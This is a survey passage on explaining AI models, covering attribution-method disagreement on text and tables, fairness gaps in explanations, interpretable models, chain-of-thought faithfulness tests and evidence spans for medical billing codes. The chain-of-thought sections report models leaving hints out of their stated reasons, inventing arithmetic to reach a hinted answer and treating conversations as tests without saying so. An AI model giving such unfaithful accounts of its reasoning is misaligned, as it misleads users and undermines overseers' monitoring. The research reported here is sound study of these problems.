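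On AG News, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each explanation method ranked highest. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average at most about one of the 11 words held the same position in both lists. They conclude that the methods disagreed more than on the tabular datasets, and suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of inputs. Disagreement also differed between the tabular datasets, and was greater on German Credit than on COMPAS.

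Chance agreement explains part of this pattern. If two methods ranked $n$ inputs at random, they would put the same input in a given position with probability $1/n$, so rank agreement would average $1/n$. Feature agreement would average $k/n$, where $k$ is the length of the lists.

| Data | Inputs | Length of lists | Feature agreement by chance | Rank agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
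| German Credit | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| AG News | about 44 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A rank agreement of 0.1 would therefore be worse than chance on COMPAS but four times better than chance on AG News. Feature agreement is just as hard to compare. The highest figure that Krishna and colleagues mention for AG News is 0.61, between two closely related gradient methods. On COMPAS, two lists of five columns out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6.

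Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, since the correlation between random rankings averages zero however many inputs there are. By this measure, agreement between methods does not look clearly worse for text than for tabular data. On AG News, a text dataset, LIME's correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. On COMPAS, a tabular dataset, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants.

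The text model was also of a type not used on the tables, an LSTM, which is an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence word by word. On the tables, the methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a plain weighted sum, so the text model's complexity may explain some of the gap. The choice of unit may matter too. On photographs divided into meaningful regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, much higher than on words. Grouping words into phrases might make the methods agree more, but Krishna and colleagues did not try it.

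Low agreement is a problem for anyone who has to use the explanation, whatever the cause. A lawyer who gets two different lists of important words has no obvious way to choose between them. Of the 14 practitioners who had encountered disagreements, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two measured faithfulness. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations of a COMPAS prediction, many chose LIME or SHAP because they considered them better for tables, a rule that doesn't help with text.

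Text also adds a new source of disagreement between explanation methods, which is the position of each word. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order, and gave each sequence a random label. Then they trained BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT to predict the labels. Because the labels were random, the models had nothing to learn and did no better than guessing. Across a thousand test sequences, an unbiased method should therefore give its top score to each of the 20 positions about equally often.

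Instead, the methods clearly gave some tokens more importance than others. Kamp and colleagues measured each method's distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the simplest gradient method scored 0.66 and strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while LIME scored 0.07. If this unevenness came only from the model, every method would show it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal it. Both were close to zero for all the methods, because removing tokens hardly changes the output of a model that has learned nothing.

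The biases were smaller on a real task, recognising statements about causes. The researchers put the three sentences of each test text in all six possible orders, so that no position had an advantage. Explanations of BERT still tended to give more weight to the last sentence, especially in texts without a causal statement. A doctor reading highlights in a long note could mistake this kind of bias for a sign that the end of the note mattered most. Tables have no real counterpart to this bias, because the order of their columns normally carries no meaning.

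Kamp and colleagues also offer a tentative way to judge disagreements between methods. In all six pairings of a model with an artificial dataset, the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the others was also the most biased, so an outlier deserves extra suspicion. Agreement is weaker evidence that methods are unbiased, since gradient methods may agree because they share most of their calculation.

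### Are explanations equally good for everyone?

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* why the average quality of explanations is not enough. In their example, a diagnostic model wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. For male patients, the explanation lists the hospital's name, so the doctor ignores the model. For female patients, it lists fever and heart rate, so the doctor trusts the model. Women then receive more wrong diagnoses, even if the model is equally bad for both.

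One study tested six attribution methods on three tables, with two types of model for each table, for a total of 36 combinations. It measured how well the explanations matched the model, how much they changed when the input changed slightly or the method was rerun, and how many columns they involved. In 20 of the 36 combinations (56%), at least one measure differed significantly between two groups defined by sex or race.

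Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity, meaning how often the simple model inside an explanation gives the same answer as the model it explains. The largest gap came from LIME's explanations of a neural network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, where fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. LIME's other gaps by this measure ranged from 0.1 to 7 points, and were below one point for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. SHAP had no gap when it used all the columns, because its contributions always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when explanations used fewer columns, as they usually do in software.

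The gender study by Dhaini and colleagues found significant differences between sentences about men and sentences about women in 72.4% of 5,040 comparisons. In 54.8%, the difference was also considerable, which they define as at least a fifth of a standard deviation. The 72.4% doesn't show that text is worse than tables, where the figure was 56%, because the two figures count different things.

Dai and colleagues reach 56% by counting a combination if any of its measures shows a gap. If every measure is counted separately, the same results show a gap in 18.5% of 162 cases. Dhaini and colleagues count every measure and each of five training runs separately. The statistical tests differ even more. Dai and colleagues compared five averages for one group with five for the other, and with so few numbers a difference is significant only if the two sets hardly overlap. Dhaini and colleagues compared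 the scores of individual sentences, so even much smaller differences could be significant.

The choice of tasks also raised the figure for text. In two of the four text datasets, the model had to recognise gender, so gender was bound to affect its output. On those datasets, the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency differed between men and women in more than 95% of runs. On COMPAS records written out as text, where gender has a weaker influence, they differed in fewer than 40%. Dai and colleagues also used COMPAS, but they compared racial groups, so the results can't be compared directly even on this shared dataset.

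Explanations can be worse for one group than for another in text as well as in tables, but advice about which method to choose does not carry over. On tables, the gradient method called Integrated Gradients had significant gaps most often (33% of comparisons), followed by SHAP (30%) and LIME (11%). On text, Integrated Gradients had considerable gaps least often (49%), followed by LIME (57%) and SHAP (59%). A hospital that picked LIME because of its record on tables would have no reason to expect fairer explanations of clinical notes.

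### Can a transparent model do the job?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when a decision matters, people should use a model they can read, so that they don't need such explanations. An explanation that consists of a second, simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if it imitated the original perfectly, we could use it instead. If the two models agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which.

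A model that imitates another may give the same answers for different reasons. Journalists at ProPublica imitated the COMPAS risk score with a model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In that case, a model that uses race would predict the score fairly well even though COMPAS doesn't use race to calculate it.

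According to Rudin, the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, is a myth, particularly for tabular data with meaningful features. Three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. Among the models that Krishna and colleagues trained for their own experiments, a weighted sum was also at least as accurate as a neural network. Both were 84% accurate on the COMPAS dataset, and on German Credit the weighted sum reached 74% and the neural network 70%.

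Raw text doesn't meet Rudin's condition. A weighted sum of word counts is easy to read, but it ignores word order. Many of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that models designed to be explainable often perform worse, and that this matters most in fields such as medicine and law, which need both accuracy and explanations.

One way to apply findings from tabular data to text is to turn the text into a table first. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. The team built meaningful features from these records, looked at the results and improved the features. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The most accurate models were simple ones that used these features.

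A hospital could do the same by extracting fields such as "pneumonia: ruled out" and "fever: present" from each note. A readable model would then calculate the risk from these fields. Extracting fields would keep "no" together with "pneumonia". A doctor could also correct a wrong entry and see how the risk changes.

But a person or program has to fill in the fields, so Rudin's own warning about typing errors also applies to text. With 130 entries and a 1% error rate per entry, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one mistake. At the same rate, extracting 20 fields per note would leave at least one mistake in about 18% of notes. If the extraction program overlooks the "no" in "no pneumonia" and records pneumonia as present, the second model's explanation will accurately describe how pneumonia raised the calculated risk, but it will be wrong about the patient.

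Concept bottleneck models combine the two steps in one system. The model scores the input on a set of concepts that people can understand, then calculates the answer from those scores alone. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to hate speech and to replies that oppose it. Its concepts are adjectives, because people understand them easily, and a large language model scores how well each adjective fits the text. A moderator can see that a high score for "hostile" led to the decision, but explaining that score still requires explaining the language model that gave it.

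Developers can also let the model learn its own concepts and then name them afterwards. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small modules to several layers of a language model. Each module reduces the model's long lists of numbers to a few concept scores, and only these scores reach the final step. Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary ModernBERT for detecting toxic comments. It fell for recognising fine-grained emotions, especially rare ones, though a version built on an already trained classifier recovered much of the loss. When the model had to fill in a missing verb from its whole vocabulary, the version without concepts ranked the possible words better.

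Ranjbar and colleagues check that the concepts matter by switching off the ones that most support an answer and comparing the effect with switching off the same number at random. A much larger effect shows that the final step uses those concepts, but not that their names are right. Another language model helps propose the names from typical phrases and examples, and Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a name can sound convincing when the evidence for it is weak. For instance, a concept named "threat" might really respond to swearing.

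Concept scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model scores insults 0.81 for "hostile" and threats 0.82. The final step could use the second decimal to tell them apart, although a reader would take both scores to mean "very hostile". *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a paper on images, describes leakage as a cause of high accuracy with unfaithful explanations. Training the two steps separately and allowing only yes-or-no concepts makes leakage much less likely but also lowers accuracy significantly. A concept model's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that Rudin's argument holds for text, since some of that accuracy may come from information the reader cannot see.

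### When a language model reads a table

Explaining a model of tabular data can involve the same difficulties as explaining a model of text if the model is a language model. In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) trained a language model with eight billion parameters to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They wrote each row of the table as a line of text, beginning, for example, "age:50 workclass:private". They did the same with a table of heart patients.

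Standard attribution for text would remove single tokens, and deleting the "5" from "age:50" could change the person's age to 0. TabSHAP instead removes whole entries, the natural units of a table. It runs the model on up to 800 different selections of entries and compares the probabilities of the possible answers with those for the full row. An entry scores high if the probabilities stay closer to those for the full row when it is included than when it is left out. TabSHAP then rescales the scores so that the lowest is zero and they add up to one. The rescaled scores show how much an entry mattered but, unlike ordinary SHAP scores, not whether it counted for or against the person, which a lender would need to know to write a refusal notice.

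When Chaudhary and colleagues deleted entries in the order of their TabSHAP scores, the model's confidence fell faster than when they used a random order or one taken from XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees. The test somewhat favours TabSHAP, because it removes entries in the same way as TabSHAP does, and the XGBoost order describes a different model.

On the income data, the two models' rankings of the columns had a correlation of about 0.65. The language model gave more weight to columns with meaningful words, such as occupation and education, while XGBoost relied more on numbers such as weekly working hours. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the language model uses what it learned about those words in pretraining. Some of the difference may come from the attribution methods, because the study used TabSHAP for one model and a version of SHAP for the other, and methods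 can disagree even about the same model. Either way, a bank that replaces its credit model with a language model cannot assume that its old explanations still apply, even if the table stays the same.

The COMPAS records in the gender study by Dhaini and colleagues are another example of a table written as text, with lines such as "1 priors, score factor 0, under 45, under 25, Hispanic, male". Gender is a single word in these records, just as it would be a single column in a table. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency still differed significantly between men and women in 63% of runs, so clues to gender scattered through the wording cannot be the only cause of such gaps.

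### Which findings transfer

Dhaini and colleagues' claim holds for specific figures and rankings of methods, but it is too strong for the general warnings. Explanation methods disagree on text as they do on tables, and explanations can be worse for some groups in both. Disagreement is probably greater for text in practice, because a text has more inputs and adds position biases. These studies don't show how much of the increase is due to language itself. Measuring that would take an experiment that presents the same records as a table and as ordinary prose, with the same type of model and the same measures for both. There is also no sound estimate of whether text makes the differences between groups larger.

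Rudin's finding holds for text only if someone can turn the text into reliable columns. The grid project shows that this is possible with a lot of expert work, but the concept models of 2025 and 2026 were tested on emotions, abuse and news topics, not on patient records, judgments or loan files. Nearly all the evidence on text also comes from models that choose from a short list of labels, so the findings from tables remain largely untested for models that write whole paragraphs.

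## Whether a model's own written reasons explain its answer

A language model that rejects a credit applicant can also write a justification for the rejection, whereas a credit model built on tabular data outputs only a number that someone else has to explain.

A language model writes its reasons in the same way as any other text. It calculates how likely each token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When somebody asks for reasons after the answer, the model continues with the kind of reasons that usually follow such an answer in its training data. Nothing in this process requires those reasons to match the calculation that produced the answer.

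Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to do this at length, often in a separate section that the user doesn't see. The model calculates its answer from text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to, and other things may affect the answer too. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares such text to what a tutor might say to a student, and this resemblance may be why people find it convincing.

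A language model can give plausible but unfaithful reasons even for a simple sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used a kind of lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside other addition steps. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, which gives the right sum, but left out the lookup table.

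*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in a model's explanation of its answer. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound explanation cites something that did not. If a lender's model refuses an applicant because of a foreign-sounding name but writes only about unstable income, its explanation is incomplete. If the income had no effect on the refusal, the explanation is also unsound.

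### Planting a hint

Nobody knows in advance what influenced a model's answer, so researchers add an influence of their own and check whether the reasons mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, run the test as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
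3. Keep only the questions where the model switches to D.
4. Check whether the reasons for D mention the hint.

Suppose 40 of 200 answers switch to the hinted one, and the reasons mention the hint in 10 of those 40 cases. The score is then 25%. The other 160 questions don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them. A second language model usually judges whether the reasons mention the hint, and it can be wrong. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time.

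*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter design. Its hints are always wrong, and it includes only questions the model first answered correctly, so a new wrong answer is more likely to come from the hint than from the model's own mistakes. The questions are open-ended because a model can easily pick the hinted option of a multiple-choice question by chance.

An influential early version, by Turpin and colleagues (2023), used a pattern as the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers reordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The pattern never appeared in the models' written reasons, which contained detailed arguments for B when B was wrong.

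In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to write long reasoning, using prompts that contained an explicit answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged that answer in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps of working that ended in 4, making up some of the arithmetic to get there.

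These rates depend on the hints as well as the model. In a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which developers had not trained to reason at length. Training a model to reason at length seems to help, but a figure such as 39% or 59% describes how a model behaved in one test.

### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models also often don't mention hints that changed their answers. Luo and colleagues added a user's opinion to factual questions, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options." When this changed the answer, two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, mentioned the opinion in 22.5% and 12% of cases, respectively. When told to ignore the user's opinion, Qwen mentioned it in only 2% of the answers that still followed it, and Gemma in none.

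Whether a reader learns about the hint also depends on which text they can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, from 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The model mentioned the hint only in its separate reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the visible answer in 32.3%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A doctor who sees only the answer would therefore learn about the hint in about a third of cases, and an auditor who can also read the reasoning would learn about it in 88%.

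An influence may also come from a document that the model looks up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* with 15 downloadable models, including some of the largest. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the user's profile or emails show whether the user is liberal or conservative. Among the answers that followed the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning included a decision to adapt the answer to those views.

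All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the text came from a search tool than when the same text was in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. Telling them that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Hospitals, law firms and banks often want models that search their files, so tests that put hints in the user's message may make the reasoning look more complete than it would be when models search files.

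### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasons unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse incomplete reasons with unfaithful ones. A language model does many calculations at once, and any account short enough to read has to leave most of them out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasons omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. In those cases, they then replaced all of the reasoning with three dots before the model answered. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had mattered even though it never mentioned the hint.

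The chance that a model mentioned the hint from the professor at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly raised this chance when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares next to an option.

The 90% is possible even if most explanations leave out the hint. If each attempt had a one-in-eight chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be $1-(7/8)^{16}$, or 88%. Somebody who read only one explanation would then have a seven-in-eight chance of seeing no mention of the hint.

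Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. A hint may even work through the reasoning, for example by making the model write about facts that favour the professor's answer. But many people who rely on an explanation need to know about the influence it left out. If a lender's model relied on the applicant's name and its written reasons don't say so, the applicant has been misled, whether we call the explanation incomplete or unfaithful.

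### Changing one fact in a medical question

Hints are artificial, and most patient records don't contain one. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured the effects of facts that were already in the question. They took 30 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, in which each question describes a patient and asks about diagnosis or treatment. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in these steps:

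1. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in the question, such as the patient's age and test results.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question once for each fact, removing that fact and keeping the rest.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten question 50 times, with reasons.
4. The researchers calculate each fact's real effect, which is how much the answers change when the fact is missing.
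5. They calculate its stated effect, which is the share of explanations that present the fact as an influence on the answer.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the real and stated effects, so 1 is the best possible score and 0 means no relationship.

If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question and $p'(y)$ its probability after the removal, the real effect is

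$$\sum_y p'(y)\,\ln\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a model chooses between two treatments and picks the first 90% of the time. If that share falls to 60% when a fact is missing, the fact's effect is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. A fall from 90% to 77% gives 0.07. Fifty answers are too few for precise estimates, so the researchers also use information from similar facts in other questions.

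One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, with a blood pressure of 88/55. At the hospital she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment from four options, which include cognitive behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric care. Matton and colleagues report these effects for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

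| Fact | Real effect | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Removing the patient's mental status changed the answers more than removing any other fact, but none of the explanations mentioned it. All of them cited the vital signs, whose removal had less than a quarter of the effect. A doctor who read the explanation would probably check the blood pressure, but it would give them no reason to check whether the mental status had been recorded correctly.

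For these three facts alone, the correlation is almost −1. Over all the facts in the question, Claude's score was −0.27, with a 90% credible interval from −0.75 to 0.22. Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the models' ranking is uncertain, but there was no sign that the two more advanced models were more faithful than GPT-3.5.

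The method also detects social bias. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, so that the woman now had the other candidate's age and skills, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. The model's explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

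In another question, about a rich man and a low-income man, the researchers asked the models who was "generally incompetent". The models almost always declined to choose, and the two GPT models wrote that the question was ambiguous. It was just as ambiguous when the researchers removed the men's incomes, but both GPT models then frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of income had probably triggered their safety training, so a model's written reasons can omit even a harmless or desirable influence.

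Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler test on 150 questions from the same collection. Six models, including Google's medical model MedGemma, listed the clinical concepts behind their answers, and the researchers removed one concept at a time from the question. On average, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts (21% when the model's answer was right and 40% when it was wrong). The researchers suspect that the models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

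Another explanation is that a well-described case contains several signs of the same disease. A model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing, like the credit model that added ten points for either a default or an unpaid court judgment. More signs also make a question easier to answer correctly. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a similar removal test and counts information as having no influence if it only reinforces an answer the model would give anyway.

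Some of Bolla and colleagues' removals are also hard to interpret. In their worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, they count three of the five concepts as having changed the answer. Two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions that don't appear in the case as the paper describes it, so it's unclear what removing them changed.

Matton and colleagues' test has the same difficulty with overlapping facts, although it can detect a shift from 90% to 77% that leaves the most common answer unchanged. It also relies on GPT-4o to rewrite the questions, which sometimes introduces errors. But overlapping facts can't account for the finding that the cheerleader's mental status had a large effect and no explanation mentioned it.

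### When the model needs its reasoning

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer. They require an explanation to follow sound steps, to affect the conclusion and to disclose everything relevant that influenced it. Hint tests show that models often leave out relevant influences. The written steps can also have no effect on the conclusion, because a model may have several ways to reach the same answer. In one of their examples, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12. When researchers delete that step, the model still answers 12.

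They attribute much of this to the design of current language models, which process information along many routes in parallel, while a written argument can follow only one at a time. They want independent checks before anyone treats chains of thought as explanations, but they don't want people to stop using them. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

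One reply is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. A model can only do a limited amount of calculation for each token, so in a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and read them again. Using a hint such as "the answer is D" requires no intermediate steps, so hint tests mostly show what happens when the reasoning is unnecessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) credits this point to Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Sydney Von Arx (2025), but also lists evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

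A model's better performance when it writes out its reasoning doesn't prove that the content of the reasoning matters. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, which gave the models more tokens to calculate with.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A hospital that tests one model's reasoning would therefore have to repeat the test after upgrading to a new model.

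### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine the lists of numbers that a model calculates as it works, instead of its written reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates these lists into text using two copies of the model. The first copy receives a list and writes a description of it. The second uses only that description to predict the original list. The researchers train both copies to make the predicted list as close as possible to the original, so the descriptions have to contain information about the numbers.

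Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method indicated that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without writing that it was doing so, and other methods supported the finding. The descriptions can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. A lender could use them to check whether a model had inferred an applicant's gender from a letter. To see whether gender affected the decision, the lender would still have to change the clues to gender in the letter and rerun the model.

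The descriptions are also written by a language model, so they can be plausible but wrong. Training rewards accurate rebuilding of the list but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a false detail may make the rebuilt list only slightly less accurate. Lindsey considers translation into text tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

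Lindsey's team has also moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help with safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a similar change. Hospitals and law firms that buy access to a closed model can't use these methods themselves.

### An argument to check

Written reasons are most useful when the reader can check each step. Suppose a model recommends 300 mg of a drug for a child and writes that the dose is 15 mg per kilogram and the child weighs 20 kg. A doctor can look up the dose, find the weight in the record and redo the multiplication, regardless of how the model arrived at 300. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that if a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook knowledge, the justification would still help a doctor verify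 the diagnosis. They warn that it could also make the doctor trust the model too much.

Checking the steps doesn't reveal what the model left out. If the child has kidney disease and the explanation doesn't mention it, the dose may be dangerous even if every step is correct, so the doctor also has to compare the explanation with the child's record. A wrong step also doesn't prove the answer is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment and gets the right perimeter.

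A lender that has to tell an applicant why a model refused them needs the actual causes, and the model's written reasons only suggest what to test. The lender could ask the model what change would have led to approval, make that change in the application and run the model again. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this check and a version in which the model blanks out the words it identifies as important, then judges the remaining text. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the results of such checks depend on the kind of explanation, the model and the task, so the lender would have to run them on its own applications.

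Luo and colleagues' method changes the answer to fit the stated reasons. A second model deletes every fact that the explanation did not give as a reason, and the first model answers again from what remains. On questions with hints, this raised the correlation between real and stated effects from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The method could help a lender whose model relies on gender without mentioning it. In the dosing example, however, the second model would delete the kidney disease, and the new answer would match its reasons while ignoring a fact that could make the dose dangerous.

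## Billing codes assigned from hospital notes

After a hospital stay, a coder translates the patient's notes into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. The code I10, for example, stands for essential hypertension, the common form of high blood pressure. Insurers and health systems use the codes to calculate payments, and researchers use them for statistics. Software now suggests codes for people to review.

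Unlike a doctor making a diagnosis, a coder draws no new conclusions about the patient and only assigns codes to what doctors have already documented (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *From Documents to Spans*). Coding is difficult because there is a lot of text and there are many possible codes. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) used discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The summaries averaged about 1,500 tokens and 16 codes each, and 8,922 different codes occurred. The current American version of the ICD has about 69,000 diagnosis codes.

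### What coders and auditors need

Hospitals also use models of tabular data, for example to estimate from vital signs and laboratory values whether a patient is likely to get worse. A list of the columns that contributed most to the estimate may be enough to explain it. A nurse who sees oxygen level at the top of the list knows where to find that value and can measure it again.

A coder who reads that the word "hypertension" contributed most to the code I10 still has to find the word in the notes, because it may refer to the patient's condition, a relative's or one that the doctor ruled out. The coder therefore needs to see the passage, and so does an auditor who later checks whether the record supports the bill. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) write in *MDACE* that coding software has to provide text that justifies each code. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in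 Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, Kim and Deng (2022) studied a system that predicted codes more accurately than human coders. They concluded that using it still took a professional coder's expertise because the explanations were not good enough.

The passage must also come from the right type of note. American coders can take a diagnosis from a doctor's progress note but not from a nursing note, and a procedure only from a procedure or operative note.

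### Attention weights as evidence

Mullenbach and colleagues built an early system that points to a passage for every code, called CAML. It uses attention, a step in which a model calculates how much weight to give each position in a text. CAML calculates a separate set of weights for each code, which researchers call label-wise attention:

$$\alpha_{\ell}=\text{softmax}(H^{\top}u_{\ell}),\qquad v_{\ell}=\sum_{n}\alpha_{\ell,n}h_{n},\qquad p_{\ell}=\sigma(\beta_{\ell}^{\top}v_{\ell}+b_{\ell})$$

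Here $h_n$ is a list of numbers that represents a short stretch of words at position $n$, and $H$ collects these lists for the whole note. The list $u_\ell$, learned in training, represents the kind of text that is relevant to code $\ell$. The softmax function turns the match between $u_\ell$ and each $h_n$ into a weight $\alpha_{\ell,n}$, and the weights add up to one. The model then uses these weights to average the lists in $H$ and turns the result into a probability $p_\ell$, using $\beta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, which are also learned in training. The stretch with the largest weight is the evidence span.

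A physician judged the spans for 100 predicted codes and rated 46 of CAML's as informative and 22 as highly informative. A much simpler method, which picks the words most similar to the code's official description, scored 48 and 20. The evaluation favored this method somewhat because it left out the roughly 12% of cases in which the note and the description had no words in common. But the method doesn't use the model at all, so its spans can be faithful only by chance, and the physician's ratings therefore measure only plausibility.

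Researchers had a well-known dispute in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different weights can often produce the same output, so the weights don't show why the model gave it. Wiegreffe, who had helped develop CAML, and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's actual weights can still be meaningful even if other weights are possible, and that whether they explain the output depends on what one expects of an explanation.

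A more practical fault of attention in medical coding is that it often picks out punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits, as Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) found in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. Such tokens made up 32% of the test notes but only 6% of the evidence that coders had marked. They suspect that the model stores information about the surrounding text at these positions. Models newer than CAML mix information from distant words into every position, so a large weight on a comma doesn't reveal which words the information came from. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) supports this suspicion. Its method breaks the numbers at each position into interpretable features, which revealed a hidden meaning for more than 90% of the medically irrelevant tokens, but a coder still learns nothing from seeing a comma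 highlighted.

### Evidence marked by professional coders

To compare methods without asking a physician each time, researchers needed a collection of passages chosen by coders. Cheng and colleagues published the first one, MDACE. Professional coders marked 3,934 spans, averaging about two tokens each, in the records of 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III. Another team coded 52 of these stays for doctors' fees and marked 5,563 spans.

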